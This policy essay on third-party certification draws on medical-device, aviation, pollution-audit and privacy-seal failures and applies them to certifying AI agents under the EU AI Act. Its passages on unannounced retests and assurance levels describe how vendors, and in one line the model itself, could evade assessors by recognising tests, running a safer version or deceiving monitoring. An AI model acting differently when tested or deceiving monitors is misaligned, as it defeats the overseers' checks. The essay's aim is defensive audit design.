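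The Dutch television journalist Jet Schouten presented a supermarket mandarin net as a surgical mesh for women with pelvic organ prolapse. Three notified bodies raised no fundamental objection to her file. Her experiment became one of the best-known parts of the Implant Files, a 2018 investigation of medical devices. *Scandale des implants* (Wery, 2018) describes the consortium behind the investigation as 250 journalists from 59 media organisations.

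Neither product went on sale, and a notified body that responds favourably to an enquiry might still refuse a certificate later. The reporters also sought out weak certifiers, so their results don't measure how the average one behaves. But a dishonest manufacturer can seek them out too, and a certificate from any notified body allows sales throughout the EU. If each body had a 90% chance of catching a particular bad design, and their decisions were independent, a manufacturer that tried ten of them would have a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of getting at least one certificate.

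With no agreed tests for AI agents, a vendor wouldn't need a corrupt certifier, only one whose test its agent happened to pass.

### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. The software acted on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

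The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing employees did much of the work. American law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to a manufacturer's staff, who are supposed to represent the regulator while the manufacturer pays them. The US transport department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

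In 2016 Boeing made MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Key FAA officials didn't learn the full extent of the change, so they relied on an assessment of a milder version. A congressional investigation found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated wrongly, a delay Boeing classed as potentially catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

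PIP's auditors were outsiders who never learned about the gel. Some of Boeing's representatives had the crucial information but worked inside a company with a tight schedule and a strong interest in avoiding extra pilot training. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA delegates because the expertise is mostly inside the company. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A regulator of frontier coding agents would also be tempted to delegate, since few people outside the leading AI developers know how to test these agents. Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual representatives, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with their work.

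### Which explanations the cases support

Critics of certification usually offer the same list of explanations. The evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Explanation | Case that supports it | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Certifiers check paperwork instead of the product | PIP, the fruit net | Strongly. Nobody opened an implant, and the net looked acceptable in a file |
| Manufacturers know when auditors are coming | PIP | Strongly. Staff hid the gel only when they expected an audit |
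| Manufacturers shop for a lenient certifier | The fictitious hip | Fairly well. One willing body was enough |
| Certifiers lack competence | The hip, the fruit net | Fairly well. An expert should have recognised both problems |
| The assessed company pays the assessor | Boeing | Indirectly. Representatives on its payroll felt pressure |
| Nobody knows when a certifier is liable | The PIP lawsuits | Well for the confusion, poorly as a cause of the missed fraud |

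The PIP judgments rest on purchasing records and contain little about fees, although payment is the most popular explanation for certification failures. Fees can't be ruled out as a cause, because an auditor who avoids awkward questions to keep a client leaves no trace of it. Assigning certifiers at random or paying them from a common fund would reduce the pressure to keep clients. But even if the French state had paid TÜV Rheinland's auditors, they could still have noticed nothing wrong at a warehouse that PIP had tidied the day before.

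It is also hard to tell whether reviewers lacked expertise or effort. Those who reviewed the fruit net may have known a lot about surgical mesh but spent little time on the file.

### What the EU changed

The PIP scandal heavily influenced the revision of EU law on medical devices, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). In 2013, before the revision was finished, the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. It also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine a notified body alongside the national authority that supervises it. Joint assessments make it harder for a government to approve a weak certifier in its own country.

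The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which began to apply in May 2021, turned much of this into binding law. Three of its rules answer the failures above quite directly:

- A notified body must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product.
- For the riskiest devices, it must check where appropriate that the quantities of key materials match the number of finished devices.
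- A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier applications that a body refused.

PIP used its own gel for more than seven years, so even one surprise visit every five years would have meant at least one visit during the fraud. The materials check is almost exactly what the French courts said TÜV Rheinland should have done.

The stricter regime left the EU with fewer certifiers. There were about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012, and the number fell below 60 as joint assessments removed weak ones and others withdrew. The remaining bodies then had to qualify again under the new regulation, and only about 20 had done so when it began to apply. By late 2025 the number had risen to around 50.

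Existing devices needed new certificates too, so the queues grew quickly. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Many assessments took more than a year. Doctors warned that some specialised products, such as heart catheters for newborn babies, might disappear because their small sales didn't justify the cost.

In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older medical devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on each device's risk. Thousands of products could stay on sale under the rules that had failed in the PIP case, because there weren't enough certifiers to apply the new ones. The same could happen with agents if lawmakers required certificates before anyone had trained the people to issue them. The problem would be worse for software, because an agent may be obsolete after an 18-month wait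 for a certificate.

### The December 2025 proposal

The European Parliament called for an urgent revision of the medical device rules in October 2024, and the Commission proposed one on 16 December 2025. The proposal would remove the five-year limit on certificates and replace full renewals with periodic reviews. It would also make routine audits less frequent for many manufacturers, allow more of them to be done remotely, and lower notified bodies' fees for small companies. Notified bodies would make surprise visits mostly when they had grounds for suspicion, instead of on a fixed timetable.

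Parliament's public health committee is leading work on the proposal. Parliament and the Council must both approve a text before any notified body's duties change.

Judging by the PIP case, some parts of the proposal are much riskier than others. Fewer routine audits would probably reduce safety very little, since 13 of them found nothing at PIP. Remote audits work well for software but are riskier for factories, where a camera shows only what someone points it at. Limiting surprise visits to suspicious cases is the most worrying change because it returns to the reasoning of the Schmitt ruling, under which a certifier has to investigate only if it has signs of a problem. PIP gave its certifier few obvious signs until late 2009. If negotiators keep the materials check, it could provide some.

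### How many unsafe products did certifiers stop?

Defenders of certification reply that scandals are a biased sample, because the press reports ruptured implants but rarely learns of implants that a manufacturer redesigned after a certifier questioned them. If notified bodies turned away a hundred dangerous devices for every scandal like PIP, the system might be well worth the money.

The PIP breast implant scandal doesn't show what share of unsafe devices notified bodies catch, so it can't establish that certification is useless. But the missing evidence doesn't favour certifiers either. The fraud at PIP went undetected for more than seven years, so other failures may still be hidden, and a manufacturer that redesigned its implant might have done so without certification, for fear of lawsuits.

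A *BMJ* study by Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe or the United States. Of those that reached the European market first, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States, where the regulator itself reviews the riskiest devices. This suggests that stricter checks before sale catch more problems, although manufacturers may have launched their more experimental devices in Europe, which could also explain the difference. The study compared two kinds of approval, so it doesn't show how either compares with no approval.

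Regulators could measure how often each certifier catches defects by mixing products with planted defects into its ordinary applications, a systematic version of what the journalists did. This would be fairly easy for agents, since a vendor's engineers can copy an agent and plant a fault in it, whereas dozens of faulty hips would be hard to make. The planted faults would have to include deliberate fraud, such as a model that differs from the one in the file, because a certifier can be very good at finding honest mistakes and still miss a fraud like PIP's.

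## Choosing, paying and supervising the certifier

The PIP case does not show how much it matters that vendors choose and pay their certifiers. A large experiment with pollution auditors in India provides much better evidence.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced private pollution audits because state inspections appeared to have failed. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. The written safeguards seemed good. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

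Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how well this worked at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them, chosen at random. The researchers sent independent technicians to a sample of these plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the technicians found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the technicians'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

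Price competition had made honest audits almost impossible. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably inventing readings.

At the other 233 plants, the researchers changed the auditors' terms:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
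- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 5% of readings. About six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them were still over the limit. The average is also sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves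 the effect.

The result on honesty is more robust. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new terms. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and pay for accuracy. The higher fee may have helped too. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that it had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise that step. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a well-paid auditor who didn't fear a repeat check could still take a bribe. A regulator that copied only the central pool shouldn't expect the same results.

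Repeat checks of AI agents would be harder. The technicians in Gujarat used the same instruments as the auditors and compared the results with the same legal limits. A medical triage agent has no such agreed test, so the checker would have to rerun the certifier's own test on the same version before trying new cases.

An honest report also has little effect unless someone acts on it. The regulator in Gujarat had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so an unfavorable report could be expensive for a plant. If hospitals keep buying a triage agent after an unfavorable report, its vendor has little reason to improve it.

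### How a lax seal attracts the wrong companies

A certifier can mislead buyers without falsifying anything. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. Its software gave each website a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also used an isolated virtual computer to install the programs a site offered and look for spyware.

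A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if honest sites are more likely to get one than untrustworthy sites. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sites are untrustworthy. They have the most to gain from looking respectable, so 20% of them get the seal, compared with 10% of the honest sites. Then 10 of the 105 sites with a seal are untrustworthy (9.5%), compared with 40 of the 895 without one (4.5%), which makes the seal a warning sign.

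TRUSTe did little to keep dishonest sites out. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that TRUSTe had revoked two certifications in ten years. TRUSTe had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman points out that a certifier is unlikely to set strict rules when it earns money for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

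But payment by the client can't be the whole explanation. BBBOnline, a rival seal that was also paid for by its clients, had somewhat stricter requirements and was a mildly good sign.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures don't contradict Edelman's, because sites can improve and still be worse than average. TRUSTe's better defence is that it certified privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor mostly looked for spam and malicious software. The seal may have been accurate but covered much less than visitors assumed. Buyers of agents could make the same mistake by reading a certificate for careful spending as a certificate of general safety.

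### Which factory auditors report more

Large brands use auditors to check their suppliers' factories for violations such as child labour and blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before. Teams with less training or experience also reported fewer, as did all-male teams.

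These auditors were not randomly assigned, so the study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Buyers may choose to pay for audits at factories they already distrust, which would produce the same pattern even if payment had no effect on the auditors. But the finding on payment is consistent with the one from Gujarat, and the study also gives reasons to consider who is on the audit team.

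For a complex agent, replacing the certifier's whole team every year would waste a lot of knowledge. A new team might need weeks to understand how the water-utility agent controls its pumps. Replacing a third of the team each year seems a better compromise. Rotation alone can't do much, since Gujarat's auditors already had a three-year limit.

### The allegations against Delve

Many software companies show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on the company's security controls. Start-ups now sell software that gathers the evidence for these reports and prepares clients for the audit. In 2026 an anonymous former client accused one of them, Delve, of fraud. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the main allegations are that Delve generated fake compliance reports and that its "US-based auditors" were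 shells for dubious foreign certifiers. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds the allegation that clients received identical audit reports.

Delve denies this and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Its founders call the accusations a smear campaign. Delve says that it doesn't sign reports, and that independent, licensed audit firms issue them. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory, but neither news outlet confirmed the allegations, which remain unproven. The AICPA, the American accountants' body that sets the standards for SOC reports, says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name.

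Whatever the truth about Delve, a company that promises clients a quick certificate has a reason to send them to an auditor who asks few questions. To protect themselves, buyers of agents can easily check who signed the certificate, whether that firm is licensed or accredited, and who chose it. In its response, Delve offered customers an engagement letter from the auditor to show their own clients. Any agent vendor with a genuine certificate should be able to supply such a letter.

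### Who should pick and pay

The vendor doesn't have to choose its own certifier, but the alternatives have weaknesses too.

| Who picks the certifier | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The vendor | It can drop a strict certifier |
| One buyer | That buyer | Other buyers repeat the work |
| A group of buyers | Vendors, through a common fund | Somebody has to organise the group |
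| A regulator, at random | Vendors, through a levy | The pool may contain few competent certifiers |
| An insurer | The insurer, from premiums | It cares mainly about losses it covers |

Buyers can copy part of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. Forty hospitals could contribute €5,000 each and commission a €200,000 assessment of the triage agent, but a forty-first hospital would benefit without paying. The hospitals could avoid this by requiring every vendor that bids for their business to pay a fixed sum into a fund, and letting their association choose the certifier.

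Random assignment prevents vendors from shopping for a lenient certifier, but it works only if most candidates are competent. If only two certifiers out of ten understand water treatment, a random draw will usually pick one that doesn't. A regulator would have to draw from a shortlist for each kind of agent, and a shortlist of two leaves room for collusion.

According to CDT, some American proposals would build up a market of "independent verification organizations", while others would create a single testing body or have a government agency approve AI systems before release. A market would still have the problem of lenient certifiers unless somebody repeated their work. A single body would avoid that problem, but a weakness in its tests would affect every certificate, and buyers would have no second opinion.

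The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. That could happen if a certificate gave vendors a legal defence while the certifier tested only the harms that were easiest to measure. Changing who pays the certifier would not make it easier to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, which the paper describes as notoriously hard.

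### Terms for a certification contract

Even when the vendor chooses and pays the certifier, the contract can reduce the certifier's temptation to favor the vendor. The table gives possible terms for the triage agent, with illustrative numbers.

| Subject | Term | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | The certifier has not designed or advised on the agent or its safeguards in the past three years | The certifier marks its own work |
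| Fees | The vendor pays a fixed fee whatever the result, and the certifier publishes it | The certifier earns more by passing agents |
| Access | The certifier may examine the version patients use, its logs, all test records and the model supplier's invoices, and may question staff | The vendor submits a safer version |
| Retests | The certifier tests the agent four times a year without notice | The vendor prepares for the test |
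| Scope | The certificate lists the languages, patient groups and harms that the certifier did not test | Buyers assume the certificate covers everything |
| Adverse findings | The certifier may tell regulators at once and publish after 30 days | The vendor buries a bad result |
| Liability | Hospitals and patients may claim up to €5 million from the certifier for negligent work | Carelessness costs the certifier nothing |

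The ban on earlier work has to cover some jobs that look like independent testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the largest AI developers, notes that outside assessors sometimes add expertise or staff to a developer's own assessments instead of evaluating its safety claims. That can make an agent safer, but an assessor who has worked on the vendor's own assessments shouldn't sign the certificate.

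Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion article, she argues for several similar terms, including disclosure of commercial relationships and freedom to report unfavourable findings. She was responding to a White House accord that calls for independent assessments without defining independence. She also argues for minimum qualifications, but these would protect established firms like hers from new competitors, so a regulator should be more sceptical of that argument than of her case for disclosure.

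A published fee is more informative alongside the certifier's total income. A certifier can afford to lose a vendor that provides 2% of its revenue, but probably not one that provides 60%. Losing their clients would threaten the survival of most commercial certifiers. In the discussion below *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, however, a commenter from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that losing official relationships with AI developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to the group.

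The certifier should run unannounced retests from ordinary accounts that the vendor can't recognise, which also makes it harder for the model to recognise a test. Retesting software is cheap compared with visiting a factory, and the voluntary AIUC-1 certification for agents already includes quarterly retests, according to Desai.

The certifier also has to confirm that it tested the version patients use. For the vendor's own code, it can compare the two versions' cryptographic hashes, which are short strings calculated from the files. If anyone alters a file, its hash changes. The vendor doesn't have the files for a model it rents from another company, so the certifier has to rely on the supplier's invoices and usage records instead.

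The right to publish needs an exception for attacks that still work. A certifier that discovers how to extract patients' records could publish how severe the problem is and when it was found, but withhold the method until the vendor has fixed the problem. The 30-day period shouldn't restart whenever the vendor asks for more time.

Someone without a contract may also find a serious fault. At a workshop summarised by Princeton CITP, the university's technology-policy centre, experts called for legal protection for outside evaluators of AI systems. A vendor can offer some of this protection by promising not to sue anyone who tests its agent in good faith and reports the fault privately first. A vendor that refuses should have to explain why.

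### How much liability is enough

As with a vendor's declaration, deterring a certifier from skipping tests requires an expected penalty larger than the savings. If a certifier would save €50,000 by skipping some tests and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed €500,000. If the contract limits liability to the certifier's fee of, say, €150,000, the expected penalty is only €15,000.

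Repeat checks reduce the liability needed to deter a certifier from skipping tests. If another body repeats a random 20% of certifications, and a repeat always exposes skipped tests, the chance of getting caught rises from 10% to 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). A penalty of about €180,000 is then enough. It is also easier to prove that a certifier skipped a test than to prove that the missing test caused a patient's death, so the certifier can expect to pay within months instead of after a decade in court.

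Compensation needs a higher figure, so the table sets the limit on claims at €5 million. Unlimited liability would in principle be better for victims, but small certifiers couldn't insure against it and might leave the market. Those that stayed could narrow every certificate until it covered almost nothing.

### Levels of assurance

Two certifiers can issue certificates with the same wording after getting very different amounts of access. One may have used the agent through a public website for a week, while the other interviewed the engineers and read the logs. Proposals for auditing frontier AI companies therefore include a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

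Certificates for agents could use a similar scale based on what the vendor could still hide.

| What the certifier can use | What it can establish | What a dishonest vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | How the agent behaves on the certifier's tasks | Run a safer version during the test |
| Logs, code and test records as well | Whether safeguards work and whether the records are consistent | Withhold or falsify records |
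| Staff, suppliers and invoices as well | Whether the vendor's records match other people's | Change the agent after the assessment |
| Permanent access to the live system | Whether the agent changes or starts to fail | Deceive the monitoring, which is much harder |

A higher level of assessment isn't always worth the money. Testing through an ordinary account is probably enough for the claim that a meeting scheduler doesn't double-book its user, because the vendor would gain little from an elaborate fraud. Every certificate should state its level, because otherwise a vendor can pay for the cheapest assessment and advertise it in the same words as a competitor that opened its records to the certifier.

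Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because either way they can't get anything done. An engineer who knows which safeguard keeps failing can save a certifier weeks of reading.

### Auditors with a desk at the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings.

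These evaluators would learn far more than an auditor who visits once a year, but they might lose their independence. Chiodo points out that auditors who have a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The problem was worse at Boeing, where the people representing the regulator were Boeing's own employees. Short terms would help, as would a rule that evaluators can't take a job with the company for a year or two afterwards.

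Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the published findings. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo and Edwards are sceptical, with some reason, because almost any detailed account of a failure contains something proprietary. But publishing a report in full would be reckless if it explained how to steal a model. An outside arbitrator with security clearance could decide disputed cuts, and the report could at least state how many passages the company removed and why.

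### Trade secrets and security

Vendors object that wide access puts their secrets at risk. The risk is real, especially when one certifier works for several competitors. If the certifier kept copies of five companies' models, a single break-in could expose them all. An employee might also unintentionally carry ideas from one client to another.

However, a certifier can check most safety claims without seeing the vendor's most valuable secrets. It can check the shopping agent's spending limit by reading the payment code and the logs, without seeing the files that make up the model. When it needs something sensitive, it can work on the vendor's premises and take away only its notes. The European technology-policy think tank interface argues that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can create a safe environment for outside evaluations that protects commercially sensitive details.

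Protecting users' confidential information is harder than protecting the vendor's. The triage agent's logs are medical records, and the patients who consulted the agent did not agree to let a certifier read them. The vendor could remove names and draw a random sample, but it would then control which records the certifier sees. It would be safer if the certifier chose the record numbers and the hospital removed the names, because the hospital has less to gain than the vendor from hiding a failure.

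### Too few people with the skills

Chiodo also says an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. That may be manageable for a vendor with eight engineers, but for a frontier AI company it would mean recruiting from a small group of specialists whom the AI companies also want to hire.

The wider profession is still immature. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. To build up a market of assessors, interface recommends grants, competitions and other public funding. This funding should help eventually, but it can't produce experienced auditors within a year.

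The contract terms above would make the shortage worse. A ban on recent design work excludes some of the people who know an agent best, and repeating 20% of certifications takes roughly a fifth more work. This is a better reason to require certification for fewer agents than to drop the repeat checks, because the Gujarat audits were plentiful and cheap before the experiment, yet 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance.

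Certifiers can also limit a certificate to what they are competent to assess. A team that understands payment systems but not machine learning could certify that the shopping agent cannot bypass its spending limit, and list everything else as an exclusion. Many buyers would find that more useful than a broad certificate from the same team.

### Can the state do it instead?

A government laboratory doesn't need the vendor's fee, and it may have access to classified information about attacks. But governments have their own conflicts of interest, because they want their AI companies to beat foreign rivals and their armies and tax offices are often large customers. The US Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict, since it both collected revenue from offshore oil and regulated rig safety. The government broke up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010.

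State inspections had also failed in Gujarat, so the court turned to private auditors to make up for them. Having public employees do the work instead of private ones doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it.

It looks more promising to have private certifiers do most of the assessments, while a public body repeats a random share of them and publishes how often the results differ. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that repeated the readings belonged to a different class of auditor, so they could never compete for the same plants. University laboratories could repeat the assessments of agents, provided they don't take research money from the vendors whose certificates they check.

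## Which route EU law assigns to an AI agent

Most vendors of AI agents in the EU will never have to hire a certifier. The 2024 AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk, and it lets vendors carry out most of those assessments themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's rules in July 2026 and postponed others.

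To work out its route, a vendor checks whether Article 6 of the Act classes the agent as high-risk, then whether an exemption applies, and then which procedure Article 43 prescribes. An agent that isn't high-risk can go on sale without an assessment under the Act. The vendor must still make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and other laws, such as consumer protection and product liability law, continue to apply.

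### Is the agent high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text, where the employment entry covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which is what the CV-screening agent does. The shopping agent spends people's money, but it isn't on the list because the entry on credit concerns systems that score a person's creditworthiness.

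The vendor has a lot of control over an agent's classification because it depends on the agent's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the vendor describes in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor couldn't avoid high-risk status by excluding hiring in its terms of service if its advertisements showed the agent picking candidates.

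Human supervision doesn't change the classification either. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. A vendor therefore can't argue that having a recruiter make the final decision stops its agent from being high-risk.

A vendor might also try to split one high-risk agent into several harmless ones. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the draft guidelines treat agents that feed data to a decision-making system as part of that system. Freshfields, another law firm, describes a narrow exception for separable components that do purely procedural or preparatory work. An agent that books interviews with candidates a recruiter has already chosen could probably stay outside the high-risk category, but one that collects applicants' social media posts for the agent that ranks them could not.

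For the water supply, Annex III covers only AI used as a safety component, a term the 2026 amendment redefined. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for convenience or to optimise performance don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. So an agent that only moves pumping to hours when electricity is cheap might fall outside the high-risk rules, if a mistake could only raise the electricity bill. The rules do cover an agent that controls chlorine dosing, however its vendor describes it.

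### An exemption that vendors grant themselves

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
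- it prepares for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. A tool that copies names and dates from CVs into a spreadsheet might qualify, but the CV-screening agent doesn't, because ranking candidates is profiling.

A vendor doesn't need approval to claim the exemption. It must write down its reasoning before the sale, register the system in a public EU database and show the reasoning to any authority that asks. The database entry also had to briefly summarize the vendor's grounds until the 2026 amendment removed that requirement to reduce paperwork. Outsiders can still see which condition a vendor relies on, but not why it thinks its system meets that condition. The change seems to save little work, since the vendor still has to write out its full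 reasoning, and a rejected applicant or a journalist could have used the summary to spot a bad argument.

### Which procedure Article 43 requires

If the agent is high-risk and no exemption applies, Article 43 determines who assesses it.

| High-risk system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Any listed use except biometrics | Internal control by the vendor |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The vendor chooses internal control or a notified body |
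| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and other products in Section B of Annex I | The product's own law only |

Biometrics here means identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, or recognising their emotions. If the shopping agent's vendor added a feature that read the user's mood through the phone's camera, and no harmonised standards existed, the agent would go from needing no assessment to needing one by a notified body. The Commission can write common specifications to replace harmonised standards that are missing or inadequate. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority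 acts in place of the notified body.

For hiring, water supply and the other listed uses, the vendor assesses itself even if no standard exists. The vendor can pay for a voluntary certificate, but it has no official role in the procedure.

### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces, is only four short points long. Together with the formalities in later articles of the Act, it requires the vendor of the CV-screening agent to do the following:

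1. Verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, which covers design, testing, data, incident reporting and staff responsibilities.
2. Examine its own technical documentation and judge whether the agent meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. Verify that its design process and its plan for monitoring the agent after release match the documentation.
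4. Sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking, register the agent in the EU database and keep the documents for ten years.

No outsider sees the evidence unless an authority asks for it. The requirements also leave the vendor a lot of discretion. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number. Two vendors could sign the same declaration in good faith even if one's agent overlooks twice as many qualified applicants as the other's.

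Jacobs and colleagues point out that under Annex VI the vendor checks its quality system only once, whereas a notified body would have to keep auditing it. The vendor also has a separate legal duty to monitor the agent after release, but nobody routinely checks whether it does.

### Assessment by a notified body, step by step

Annex VII describes a much more demanding procedure:

1. The vendor applies to a notified body, lists the systems that its quality system covers and declares that it has not made the same application elsewhere.
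2. The notified body assesses the quality system against Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision.
3. It examines the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data where it needs them.
4. It can demand more evidence or more tests. If the vendor's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own.
5. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model, including the model's parameters.
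6. It issues a certificate or explains its refusal. If the training data caused the refusal, the vendor must retrain the system before applying again.
7. It audits the vendor periodically and may test the system again. The vendor must tell it about planned changes that could affect compliance.

A certificate lasts up to four years for the uses in Annex III and up to five for regulated products, and the notified body can extend it after a new assessment. The association of Europe's accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for these notified bodies. Jacobs and colleagues agree because the procedure examines the product's documentation as well as the company.

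These powers go well beyond an audit of procedures, but they have a weakness familiar from the PIP breast implant case. The notified body has to run its own tests only if the vendor's tests don't satisfy it, and a dishonest vendor will submit tests that do. Annex VII doesn't require unannounced visits or a comparison of the model supplier's invoices with the agent's traffic. A hospital or public buyer that wants those checks has to require them by contract.

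The vendor normally chooses the notified body, but the 2026 amendment made an exception for companies that develop both a general-purpose model and a system based on it. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment that the Act requires of such a system, and it must pass the work to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf. The vendor pays for the assessment but can't choose a lenient certifier. The exception doesn't cover AI in regulated products, so it will mostly matter for biometric systems.

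### The circular rule for regulated products

AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the law covering that product already requires an outside assessment. If that law lets the manufacturer do its own assessment, the AI isn't high-risk, even if it is the most dangerous part of the product.

Jacobs and colleagues object that lawmakers didn't take AI into account when they sorted products by danger in most of the older laws, which weakens the case for the rule. Adding AI to a simple product can make it much more dangerous, but the product stays in the category that lawmakers chose for the version without AI. According to the AI Act's introduction, the older laws don't deal with risks specific to AI.

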